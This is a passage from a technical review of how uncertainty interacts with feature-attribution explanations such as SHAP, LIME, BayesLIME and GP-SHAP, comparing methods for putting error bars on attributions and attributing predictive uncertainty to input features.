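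The overlap also occurs in models other than forests. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations of up to 0.45 between the true aleatoric uncertainty and various methods' epistemic estimates. Forests can also underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) describes trees as poorly suited to measuring it because they extrapolate badly. Beyond the range of its training data, a tree repeats the value of its outermost leaf, so all the trees in a forest may give similar predictions for a case unlike anything they were trained on.

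Instability isn't a specific sign of ignorance either. Zhu and colleagues measured how sharply SHAP scores changed within a small distance of each case in ten small datasets. The scores tended to be less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. With a forest-based estimate of that uncertainty, its correlation with instability was positive on all ten datasets, ranging from 0.14 to 0.56. Someone who found an explanation unstable still wouldn't know whether more data would help.

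### Unstable or unfaithful

Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that explanations of uncertain cases are less faithful. They replaced each case's one to five top-ranked features with their training-data medians and measured the squared change in the prediction's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move. Predictions shifted much more for low-uncertainty cases than for high-uncertainty ones, and they infer that SHAP had found the important features only in the low-uncertainty cases.

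But removing a feature can shift a confident prediction more than an uncertain one, even when both explanations are equally accurate. Suppose the log-odds are $x_1+x_2$ and both features have a median and average of zero. For the inputs (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1), SHAP's scores equal the feature values and are exactly right. Removing $x_1$ shifts the log-odds by 2 for the first input and 0.2 for the second, so the squared shifts are 4 and 0.04. The test would rate the first explanation a hundred times better than the second, although both have an infidelity of zero.

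Such confident cases are bound to be common in the low-uncertainty group, because the variance of the trees' probabilities cannot exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is their mean. This limit is 0.25 when the mean is 0.5 but less than 0.01 when it is 0.99.

Others have found similar problems with feature removal. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest score an explanation could get on a feature-removal test varies with the model and the input. On one dataset, the maximum averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. The choice of replacement values also matters. Replacing features can create inputs unlike the training data, according to *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026).

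In another test, Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data, up to ten for every real feature, and retrained the models. The real features received a larger share of the total SHAP attribution in low-uncertainty cases than in high-uncertainty ones. Because the random columns contain no information about beans or rice, the explanations of uncertain cases were a worse guide to the world. They may still have been faithful to the model, since a forest can learn accidental patterns in random columns, and SHAP should then give those columns credit.

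An unstable explanation can also be accurate if the model itself is erratic. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the robustness of an attribution method should be judged independently of the robustness of the model. If a small change in the input alters how the model reaches its output, the explanation should change too.

### Withholding explanations above a threshold

One could use the uncertainty estimate to decide which cases to explain, whatever the cause of the instability. Mikriukov and colleagues propose calculating the uncertainty first and explaining only the cases below a threshold, such as the less uncertain half. Because a forest's variance is a by-product of its prediction, deferring half the cases halves the computation needed for explanations. Alternatively, they suggest using a more thorough method on the uncertain cases, which could reduce explainer error but can't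 supply the data the model lacked.

To test the threshold, they added noise at ten strengths to 500 test cases, which gave 5,000 noisy cases per dataset. They counted an explanation as stable if its average $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The table shows the results of deferring the more uncertain half. The middle column is their reported result, and the other two are calculated from their precision and recall.

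| Dataset | Stable among all cases | Stable among retained half | Stable among deferred half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 55% |
| Bean | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

On Bean and Rice, almost every explanation that passed the threshold was stable, but so were most of the deferred ones. Deferring half the cases is therefore too much for these datasets. On Bean, deferring 30% would still have left 98.9% of the retained explanations stable.

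On Wine, the rule helped by only about nine percentage points. The tasters' ratings are noisy everywhere, so the forest is nearly as uncertain about one wine as about another. The standard deviation of its uncertainty is half the mean, compared with about one and a half times the mean on Bean and Rice. A threshold on uncertainty therefore does little to separate the wines. When the researchers explained the neural network with LIME instead, deferring half the Wine cases lowered the average $\tau$ from 0.747 to 0.725.

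Even the good results may overstate the threshold's benefit. The test pooled inputs with mild and heavy noise and calculated uncertainty on those noisy inputs, so the threshold could have succeeded partly by detecting the noisiest ones. A lender whose applicants all fill in the form properly would benefit less from the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues have good reason to check epistemic uncertainty before they use aleatoric uncertainty to choose between a counterfactual and an attribution. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model that knows little about a case can't reliably estimate its aleatoric uncertainty.

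The evidence for the choice between explanations is mixed. Zhu and colleagues used the nearest training case with a different label as the counterfactual. When they estimated aleatoric uncertainty from a case's nearest neighbours, higher uncertainty went with a closer counterfactual, and the correlations between uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. But this estimate is high when the neighbours' labels conflict, so a case with another label is almost necessarily nearby. With the forest-based estimate, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

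They illustrate withholding explanations with only the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. One is a glass sample far from the training data, and the other is an image from a handwritten digit dataset, for which the counterfactual is meaningless. These examples show that the rule can catch a bad explanation, but not how many good ones it would discard.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tried to detect low-quality SHAP explanations. They counted an explanation as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. One signal they tested was a case's distance from the training data, a rough proxy for epistemic uncertainty. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a good explanation above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. Distance scored 0.54 on sleep data and 0.63 on census data, while a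 classifier trained to recognise bad explanations scored 0.77 and 0.94. This suggests that a threshold on uncertainty would let through many explanations that are bad for other reasons. It doesn't refute the stability results, because distance is not the same as disagreement between models and the test also required plausibility.

### One explanation at a time

An underwriter who opens the refused applicant's file sees one set of scores and can judge their reliability only by how they look. Testing whether the scores are stable would require changing the application slightly and explaining it again, and measuring their spread would require explanations from other models.

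Ordinary explanations might look different when uncertainty is extreme. In Mikriukov and colleagues' leaf photographs, the heat maps for images with very high uncertainty were diffuse even before any noise was added, while those for images with very low uncertainty highlighted veins or diseased patches. Between the extremes, the difference is slight. In Shaikhina and colleagues' census data, the complexity of exact Shapley explanations averaged 1.96 for uncertain cases and 1.88 for the others, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.22. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, choosing the more complex of two explanations, one of each kind, would identify the uncertain case about 62% of the time, and the underwriter has only one explanation to look at.

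People's ratings are no better as a guide. Stradiotti and colleagues also asked football followers to judge explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will lead to a goal, and 149 raters remained after filtering. Using distance from the training data to pick out the explanations they disliked scored 0.39, worse than chance, so if anything the raters preferred the explanations of unusual shots.

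Shaikhina and colleagues describe an anonymised motor insurance case in which this went wrong. A data scientist they call Grace saw that, for some drivers, past accidents lowered the predicted chance of a claim. She and a domain expert decided that the driving-history features were unreliable, and she deployed a model without them. She didn't check whether the original models were merely uncertain about new customers, who had no recorded history. The replacement rated more new customers as low risk, and she withdrew it early because she suspected it was missing risky ones. A negative score for past accidents would have looked the same whether it came from a bad feature, a real pattern or too little data.

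## Error bars on attributions

Error bars on attributions can show explainer error, which comes from the explanation method, or attribution spread, which comes from differences between rival models. The two look identical on a bar chart, but only attribution spread could have shown Grace how uncertain the models were about new customers. An error bar showing that spread on the score for past accidents might have made her hesitate before she dropped the driving-history features.

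### LIME's random samples

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data for which they knew which features mattered. A decision tree split the inputs into six regions using the first few of eight features, and three features determined the label within each region. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one case from each region, ran LIME 100 times on each case and recorded the top three features from each run.

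Different runs of LIME sometimes chose different features, an error in the explainer that more samples would reduce. In some regions, though, LIME mostly picked the features that the tree had used to define the regions and missed the ones that mattered locally. More samples wouldn't have helped, because LIME was drawing them from too wide an area. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the sampling tenfold for one of these cases, LIME found the local features. So repeated runs can largely agree and still be wrong about the model.

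Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. They ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants, and it consistently chose the same five features, which included race and age. They call these explanations trustworthy, partly because the explanations varied so little. The consistency does suggest that explainer error was small. They also infer that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features, but that inference would be better supported if other models that matched COMPAS's ratings equally well also relied on race and age.

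In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) also study variation between runs and explicitly leave aside the classifier's own uncertainty. They found that LIME's explanations of some cases hardly vary, and suggest that these "stable instances" could be useful for scientific discovery. That seems too hopeful, since a classifier can learn an accidental pattern from a few records and LIME can then report it identically every time. They also found that explanations varied more for more complex classifiers, so a very simple model trained on very little data could have some of the smallest error bars by this measure.

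### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Running LIME 100 times takes 100 times as much computation as running it once. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the error from a single run. Their method, BayesLIME, begins exactly as LIME does, with altered inputs $z$ around the case $x$ and a weight $\pi_x(z)$ for the closeness of each. It then fits a Bayesian linear regression to the model's outputs $y$:

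$$y=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The coefficients $\phi$ are the explanation. The error $\varepsilon$ covers the mismatch between the linear fit and the model, and the regression tolerates larger errors for more distant inputs. The result is a probability distribution for the coefficients:

$$\phi\sim\mathcal N(\hat\phi,\sigma^2V),\qquad V=(Z^\top\Pi Z+I)^{-1}$$

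Here $Z$ has one row for each altered input, $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of their weights, and $I$ comes from a prior that pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. The method estimates $\sigma^2$ from the fit. If the regression's assumptions hold, a 95% credible interval contains the coefficient with 95% probability. BayesSHAP works the same way but uses the weights that make the regression return Shapley values.

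The formula for $V$ also lets a user work out how many queries to the model an interval of a given size will need. After $S$ initial queries, the number still to go is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

where $s^2$ is the fit's average weighted squared error and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. The 4 appears because a feature that is switched on half the time has a variance of one quarter. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula makes it the distance from the coefficient to either end. Suppose $S=200$, $s^2=0.01$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$. For an interval of plus or minus 0.02, the explanation needs 768 queries in total, so 568 more. For plus or minus 0.01 it needs 3,073, four times as many.

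Slack and colleagues tried this on images of the handwritten digit 4. Their estimates of $G$ ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 queries for the loosest intervals and from 200 to 20,000 for tighter ones. When they made the estimated number of queries, the intervals were about as narrow as they had requested.

"Reliable Post hoc Explanations" tests calibration by computing 95% intervals from 100 queries and checking how often they contain the coefficients estimated from 10,000 queries. Across two tabular datasets and several classes of images, the rate was 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. These are good results for so few queries. However, the "true" coefficients come from running the same method on the same model with more queries, so calibration here means only that the intervals predict well what the method would estimate with more queries.

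"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" reports that explanations of neighbouring inputs were 53% more stable on average with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP than with LIME and SHAP, although BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on a German credit dataset. The improvement probably comes from "focused sampling", which the Bayesian versions also used and which favours altered inputs whose outputs the current fit predicts least confidently. It can't come from the Bayesian regression, because with the same altered inputs and weights, the regression's central estimate $\hat\phi$ is the same as LIME's. In a separate test on photographs of French bulldogs, explanations stabilised within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling but took over 1,000 with random sampling.

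Madaan and colleagues got a less favourable result for BayesLIME when they explained the same input repeatedly. On a diabetes dataset, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.031 between runs, compared with 0.014 for LIME. Repeating one input is a different test from comparing neighbours, so both findings can be right. The comparison deserves some caution because the same table lists a standard deviation of about $10^{45}$ for SHAP on artificial data, which looks like a numerical fault.

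### A precise explanation of a poor model

Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in the coefficients goes to zero as the number of queries grows. This happens because every query adds a contribution to the matrix $Z^\top\Pi Z$, which therefore grows in proportion to the number of queries, and $V$ shrinks accordingly. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula. If a lender trained a model on ten loans and then queried it a million times, the intervals on the explanation's coefficients would be tiny.

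Ensemble Q, from the earlier example, shows how misleading this could be. Its members compute $x_1+3x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and they fit the training data equally well. Suppose BayesLIME explains each at (1, 1) by switching features between 1 and 0. The interval for the coefficient of $x_2$ narrows around 3 for the first member and around −1 for the second. With enough queries, the two 95% credible intervals don't overlap, but both are correct because they describe different models.

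BayesLIME also reports on the error term $\varepsilon$, which converges to the linear fit's bias and so doesn't generally vanish. Users can see from it when the model is too curved near this case for a linear explanation, but it doesn't help with Q because both members of Q are perfectly linear.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that explaining a very uncertain prediction with LIME may convey false confidence. A narrow interval could make this worse, because a reader who sees "3.00 ± 0.01" next to a feature will naturally assume there was plenty of data.

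### Other error bars around one model

In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) argue that error bars should widen where a classifier's decision boundary, the surface between predicted classes, is complicated. In their illustration, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis, but their explanations have different top features because the boundary near them is so crooked.

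Their method, GPEC, explains a sample of cases and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. The uncertainty of a feature's score at a new case $x^*$ is

$$\mathbb V(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^\top(K+\Sigma)^{-1}k_*$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, $k_*$ lists the new case's similarities to the explained cases, $K$ holds the explained cases' similarities to one another, and $\Sigma$ holds the explainer error in their scores, which BayesLIME can supply. GPEC measures similarity partly by distance along the boundary, so two nearby inputs count as dissimilar if the boundary winds about between them. With one explained case, no explainer error and a maximum similarity of 1, the uncertainty is 0.19 if the similarity is 0.9, but 0.91 if it is 0.3.

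This is a useful warning that a neighbour's explanation may not carry over, but the classifier is still fixed. A crooked boundary may reflect a real pattern or overfitting to a few records, and a straight one can run through a region with no data.

CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains an ensemble, so its error bars are easier to mistake for a measure of the predictor's epistemic uncertainty. For every training example, it hides each feature in turn and records how much the predictor's error rises. It then trains a second model to predict these importance scores from the input, which makes explaining new cases fast. For error bars, it trains many copies of the second model on random resamples of the data and reports the median score and a range of quantiles. Schwab and Karlen report that the width of this range correlates strongly with the accuracy of the scores on unseen data. However,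 the copies all explain the same predictor, and the range reflects how well they have learned to reproduce its importance scores. Training them on more examples could therefore narrow the range without reducing the predictor's epistemic uncertainty.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) study methods that explain a prediction with a rule such as "if $x_2$ is below 10". Rules for neighbouring cases may contradict each other, depending on how large a neighbourhood the method considers. They call this epistemic uncertainty, and in a sense it is, since the user doesn't know which rule describes the model. Their remedy adds conditions to overly general rules, which cut a measure of contradiction by about 11% on average. Because it doesn't retrain the model or collect any data, in this report's terms it reduces explainer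 error.

### Explaining many plausible networks

The most direct way to measure attribution spread is to sample many models, explain each one and compare the scores. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) does this for images, computing an attribution map for each network drawn from an approximate posterior, the distribution of weights that remains plausible after training. The networks can come from a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network's weights.

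They then summarise the scores pixel by pixel. The cautious Intersection map shows each pixel's 5th percentile, so a pixel appears as positive only if about 95% of the networks give it a positive score. The permissive Union map shows the 95th percentile, so a pixel needs a positive score from only about 5%. Suppose 90 of 100 networks give a pixel 0.5 and the other ten give it −0.2. Its average is clearly positive at 0.43, but it gets −0.2 on the Intersection map and 0.5 on the Union map.

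Because the percentiles are computed separately for each pixel, the finished map may not resemble any single network's explanation. The average has the same weakness. In Q, the average score for $x_2$ is 1, which neither member gives. Bykov and colleagues therefore also cluster the individual maps. They found seven clusters for one picture of a pair of trousers, but they do not claim that these correspond to seven distinct solutions the network has learned.

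They tested the maps on handwritten digits placed on photographic backgrounds, where the relevant pixels are known. With a deep ensemble, the cautious map put almost all its positive relevance on the digit, compared with 94% for the average map and 77% for the permissive one. The permissive map was best at ranking the digit's pixels above the background, scoring 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The average map scored 0.50 and the cautious one 0.16.

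The cautious map did not always outperform the average map. With the Laplace approximation, its share on the digit fell to 78%, below the average map's 85%. The standard deviation across images was 0.41, almost exactly what it would be if the map scored perfectly on 78% of the images and zero on the rest. Perhaps the sampled networks' attributions differed so much on some images that no pixel was positive in nearly all of the networks.

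Bykov and colleagues trained a network with dropout to recognise lung cancer in tissue images, then compared its explanation maps with cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The ranking score was 0.65 for the ordinary explanation, 0.61 for the cautious map and 0.72 for the permissive one. These differences are modest compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.17. Bykov and colleagues suggest that a pathologist could use the permissive map to avoid missing small tumours and the cautious one to find the clearest evidence first.

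These tests show that the maps can be useful, but not that the spread is the right size, and Bykov and colleagues offer no guarantee that it is. Sampling more networks makes the percentile estimates more precise but doesn't bring the percentiles closer together. More training data should bring them closer, provided the approximate posterior narrows as it should. This is doubtful with dropout, because the spread also depends on a dropout rate chosen in advance.

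### Intervals for the best possible model

Marx and colleagues propose three ways to construct their interval for the explanation of the best possible model. Each method guarantees, under its assumptions, that the interval contains that explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

One frequentist method needs no prior beliefs about the model. It uses a bound $\epsilon_n$ that, with 95% probability, limits how far any model's average loss on $n$ training examples can be from its true average loss. The method keeps every model whose training loss is within $2\epsilon_n$ of the lowest one. If the bound holds, this set includes the best model, which is the one with the lowest true loss. The best model's training loss is at most $\epsilon_n$ above its true loss, which is no higher than the true loss of the model that fits the training data best, and that model's true loss is at most $\epsilon_n$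 above its training loss. The interval for an attribution runs from the lowest score given by any model in the set to the highest. It narrows with more data because $\epsilon_n$ falls. For neural networks, finding the extreme scores is a hard optimisation problem, and the guarantee holds only if the search finds them exactly.

The Bayesian method draws models from the exact posterior, explains each one and takes quantiles of the attribution scores. If the prior is right, the interval contains the true explanation with 95% probability given the data. But exact sampling is rarely possible for neural networks, so Marx and colleagues adapt conformal prediction, which sets error margins from past errors. They draw a model from the prior, use it to label the real training inputs, train a new model on those labels, and measure the distance between the two models' explanations. After repeating this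 many times, they use roughly the 95th percentile of the distances as the margin around the real model's explanation.

The conformal guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over models drawn from the prior, not for the particular dataset. When error is measured as distance, the margin is the same whatever the labels in the real data, but it still reflects how many training inputs there are and where they lie, which BayesLIME's intervals do not.

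Marx and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 100 records and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They knew the true model, so they could check how often each method's 95% intervals for the Shapley scores contained the true scores. As a baseline, they refitted the model 100 times and used the range of explanations.

| Method | Intervals that contain the true score | Average width |
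|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The baseline result matters most because many people would try refitting first. Refitting gives narrow intervals that miss the true score about half the time. Marx and colleagues show an example in which the best-fitting model consistently underestimates the importance of one of the two correlated features. Refitting can't reveal such an error if every fit errs in the same direction. An ensemble's attributions can vary too little for the same reason.

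The frequentist intervals are wide because they must hold in the worst case. The Bayesian intervals are much narrower but rely on the prior. When the researchers drew the true models from a distribution with a different mean from the one the method assumed, the Bayesian intervals' coverage fell to 75%. The conformal intervals became slightly wider than necessary and covered the true score 99% of the time. This is reassuring, but it is only one simulation with linear models, and the conformal intervals could be too narrow in other settings.

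Marx and colleagues also trained networks on different numbers of handwritten digits and explained their predictions for the same image of a 2. They used Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and measured each pixel's uncertainty as the gap between its highest and lowest plausible scores. The uncertainty was large with 10 training digits, fell at 100 and again at 1,000, and was negligible by 10,000. An error bar for epistemic uncertainty should shrink in this way as training data grows. BayesLIME's intervals for the same networks would have depended on the number of queries instead.

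The exact widths are less trustworthy because there is no natural prior for the weights of an image network. Marx and colleagues tried a plain Gaussian and one centred on a network partly trained on other digits. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the choice of prior.

### Shapley values as random variables

For a Gaussian process there is no need to sample models one by one. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, start from the Shapley formula, in which $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. If the function is uncertain, so is every $v(S)$. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts these values with fixed weights, and such a combination of jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian. So the scores have the distribution

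$$\phi\sim\mathcal N(Am,\;ACA^\top)$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the values $v(S)$ over all subsets, and the matrix $A$ does the Shapley averaging.

Suppose the data leave $c$ in the earlier loan-style function, $x_1+cx_2$, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the score for $x_1$ is exactly 1. The score for $x_2$ is also 1 on average, but its standard deviation is 2, so its 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to 4.9. An underwriter could see that the data determine the effect of $x_1$ but leave even the direction of $x_2$'s effect uncertain. A feature's share of the prediction's variance is different from the variance of its score and requires a separate calculation.

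Chau and colleagues compared this method, which they call GP-SHAP, with BayesSHAP on California house prices. BayesSHAP's error bars were about equally wide for all eight features, because they mainly reflect the number of feature subsets sampled. The width of GP-SHAP's bars varied by feature. Training on all the data instead of a quarter of it generally narrowed GP-SHAP's bars, and using all the subsets instead of half generally narrowed BayesSHAP's. So if every feature's error bar has the same width, the bars may be showing explainer error.

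With many features, GP-SHAP cannot use every subset, so explainer error returns. A combined version, BayesGP-SHAP, adds the two variances. Chau and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. For one patient, the tumour's worst perimeter and worst fractal dimension (a measure of how irregular its outline is) had average scores of similar size, but the model was much less certain about the fractal dimension.

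The intervals follow from the Gaussian process without any further assumption about its explanations, apart from some approximation in estimating $v(S)$, so they are only as good as the process itself. If the kernel assumes too smooth a function, the error bars will be too narrow. The formulas also don't carry over directly to Bayesian neural networks, whose scores may not be Gaussian.

### What every good model agrees on

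An interval leaves the reader to decide which conclusions it supports. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, instead report only statements that hold for every good model. They control explainer error and consider the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a family whose training loss is below some tolerance. They report that a feature has a positive score, or that one feature ranks above another, only if this is true for every model in the set.

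Laberge and colleagues illustrate the method with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles and $x_4$ has no effect. All five predict well. Averaging their SHAP scores for one case gives 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, which wrongly suggests that $x_2$ matters more. Four of the networks give that ranking, but the second most accurate one does not. The researchers would therefore report only that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both matter more than $x_3$. They leave out $x_4$ because its score is positive for some networks and negative for others.

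Five networks can't represent every good model, but for some families an exact answer is possible. In a linear model with weights $\omega$, each feature's score is a linear function $a^\top\omega$. If the best weights $\hat\omega$ have a loss of $\hat L$ and the tolerance is $\epsilon$, the good models form an ellipsoid around $\hat\omega$, and their scores run between

$$a^\top\hat\omega\pm\sqrt{\epsilon-\hat L}\;\sqrt{a^\top\left(\tfrac{H^\top H}{n}\right)^{-1}a}$$

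where $H$ holds the $n$ training inputs. Laberge and colleagues derive similar procedures for kernel ridge regression and random forests.

They applied this to house prices, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the good models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all of them, the poor quality of the building and its very small ground floor lowered the predicted price most. The lack of a garage also lowered the best model's prediction, but its effect had the opposite sign in other good models, so the explanation left it out. An ordinary bar chart would have shown it as a clear negative.

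Agreement among the good models doesn't prove that an attribution is correct, though. For a house that sold for $466,000, their predictions ranged from $350,000 to $415,000. All were at least $51,000 too low, so even where the models agreed, they had all failed to account for something about the house.

The formula also shows that more data don't automatically narrow the range. $H^\top H/n$ is an average over the training inputs, so doubling the data with more of the same kind leaves it about the same. If the tolerance is a fixed distance above the best loss, the range stays about the same too. Marx and colleagues' frequentist intervals do narrow, because their tolerance shrinks as $n$ grows. Data of a new kind would help with either tolerance. In Q's training data, $x_2$ is 0 in every record, so the range for its score is unlimited, and a few records with other values would make it finite.

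Laberge and colleagues choose the tolerance by plotting how many statements still hold at each level and looking for a bend in the curve. This is a reasonable way to get a useful explanation, but the resulting range is guaranteed only for the models within the tolerance, and the method doesn't estimate how likely the truth is to be among them.

### Passing weight noise through an explanation

All of these methods need either many explanations or a convenient family of models. Chiaburu and colleagues examine a shortcut. If a small change in the weights changes the explanation in proportion, then noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight gives the explanation a covariance of about

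$$\text{Var}(e)\approx\sigma^2JJ^\top$$

where $J$ records how fast each score changes with each weight. They compared this analytical estimate with an empirical one from many noisy copies of each of their two networks, using five attribution methods. One network predicts cars' fuel consumption and the other recognises handwritten digits.

For noise on the weights, the two estimates agreed closely in every case. This makes the analytical version attractive, because once $J$ is known, it gives an estimate for any amount of noise without computing more explanations. Some of the agreement was almost inevitable, though, because the researchers changed only the last layer's weights. The fuel network's output is a weighted sum with exactly those weights, so the scores from a method such as Integrated Gradients are exactly proportional to them. Changing earlier layers would be a harder test.

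The estimates agreed less often when the noise was added to the inputs, which represents measurement uncertainty rather than model uncertainty. For the digit network, the variation in the gradient-based explanations stayed constant however small the input noise became, although the formula predicted that it would fall. Chiaburu and colleagues trace this to the network's activation function, which makes the gradient jump between neighbouring inputs.

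The main limitation is that the researchers had to choose $\sigma$ themselves. In the function $x_1+cx_2$, the score for $x_2$ at (1, 1) is $c$, so setting $\sigma=0.01$ gives the score a standard deviation of 0.01, even if no record provides information about $c$. The formula then describes how sensitive the explanation is to the weights, not how uncertain the weights are. Replacing $\sigma^2$ with the covariance of a posterior over the weights would fix this in principle, but it requires estimating that posterior first.

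### Comparing the methods

The last column of the table is usually the quickest way to tell what an error bar measures. If more queries to the same model would narrow the bar, it shows explainer error.

| Method | What varies | What the interval or map means | Guarantee | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME, BayesSHAP | Altered inputs, one fixed model | Likely range of the coefficient after unlimited queries | Width goes to zero with more queries; good calibration in tests | More queries |
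| GPEC | Explained cases, one fixed model | How well nearby explanations predict this one | None for coverage | More explained cases nearby, a simpler boundary, less explainer error |
| CXPlain | Resampled data for the explaining model, one fixed predictor | Range of scores from retrained explaining models | None for coverage | More examples for the explaining model |
| Cautious and permissive maps | Networks from an approximate posterior | Score that about 95% or 5% of the networks reach | None for coverage | More training data, if the posterior narrows |
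| Frequentist intervals | All models within a tolerance that depends on the amount of data | Range that should contain the best model's score | Chosen coverage, if the bound holds and the search is exact | More training data |
| Bayesian intervals | Models from the exact posterior | Likely range of the true model's score, given the data | Chosen coverage, if the prior is right | More training data |
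| Conformal intervals | Models from the prior, each retrained on invented labels | Usual distance between a trained model's score and the true one | Chosen coverage on average over the prior | More training inputs |
| GP-SHAP | Functions from a Gaussian process, by formula | Likely range of the Shapley value | Follows from the Gaussian process, if its assumptions hold | More training data near the case |
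| Agreement across good models | All models within a chosen tolerance | Statements true of every good model | Exact for some families, but with no probability | A stricter tolerance or new kinds of data |
| Weight-noise propagation | Last-layer weights, with noise of a chosen size | Sensitivity of the scores to the weights | Approximate, for small changes | Choosing less noise |

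## Attributing the uncertainty itself to input features

Error bars show how far a feature's score could vary. An underwriter with an uncertain prediction may also want to know which parts of the application make the model uncertain. An uncertainty attribution addresses this by scoring each feature's contribution to the prediction's uncertainty instead of to the prediction itself.

### Explaining the variance like any other output

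The simplest approach is to write a function that runs every member of an ensemble and returns the variance of their predictions (or, for a classifier, the mutual information), then run SHAP or Integrated Gradients on that function.

This works well for ensemble Q. Its members compute $x_1+3x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, so each is $2x_2$ away from their average, and the variance is $4x_2^2$. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 4. An underwriter could see that all the uncertainty comes from $x_2$, which the total variance alone doesn't show.

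The scores add up to the uncertainty at the input minus the uncertainty at the baseline, or minus the average uncertainty over a background sample if the software uses one. Suppose the refused applicant's prediction has a mutual information of 0.92 bits and the baseline, an average applicant, has 0.90. The scores sum to only 0.02 bits, so every bar on the chart might be tiny even though the model's epistemic uncertainty is high for both applicants. The chart should therefore always include the uncertainty at the input.

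The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. Critics cited in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* show that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, and that paper uses the variance of each label's predicted probability instead. Variance also helps here because it splits exactly into contributions from single features and pairs of features.

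### Splitting the variance with a covariance matrix

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain each member separately and then compare the explanations. Suppose member $m$ predicts $y_m$, and its attributions $a_{mi}$ add up to that prediction. Then the variance of the predictions is

$$s^2=\frac1M\sum_m(y_m-\bar y)^2=\frac1M\sum_m\Big[\sum_i(a_{mi}-\bar a_i)\Big]^2=\sum_i\sum_j\text{Cov}(a_i,a_j)$$

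Squaring the sum in brackets produces one product for every pair of features, and the average of each product over the members is a covariance. So the variance of the prediction equals the sum of all entries in the covariance matrix of the attributions. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual scores, which measure attribution spread. The other entries measure whether the members' scores for two features rise and fall together.

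A third ensemble, R, has members $2x_1$ and $2x_2$. Their average is $x_1+x_2$, the same as for P and Q, so an ordinary explanation of the average is identical for all three ensembles, even though their covariance matrices differ.

| Ensemble | Members' attributions at (1, 1) | Variance of $x_1$'s score | Variance of $x_2$'s score | Covariance | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
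| P | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | (1, 3) and (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| R | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In Q, all the variance comes from $x_2$. In R, both members predict 2, so the prediction has no variance. The covariance of −1 appears twice in the matrix and cancels the two variances. Someone who saw only the diagonal would wrongly think the prediction was uncertain.

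R could easily arise in practice. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal in every training record, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ would fit equally well, and (1, 1) would be a familiar kind of case. The members do disagree, but this only affects predictions for cases such as (1, 0), where they predict 2 and 0. With strongly correlated features, the diagonal may therefore show uncertainty in many cases where the prediction is safe.

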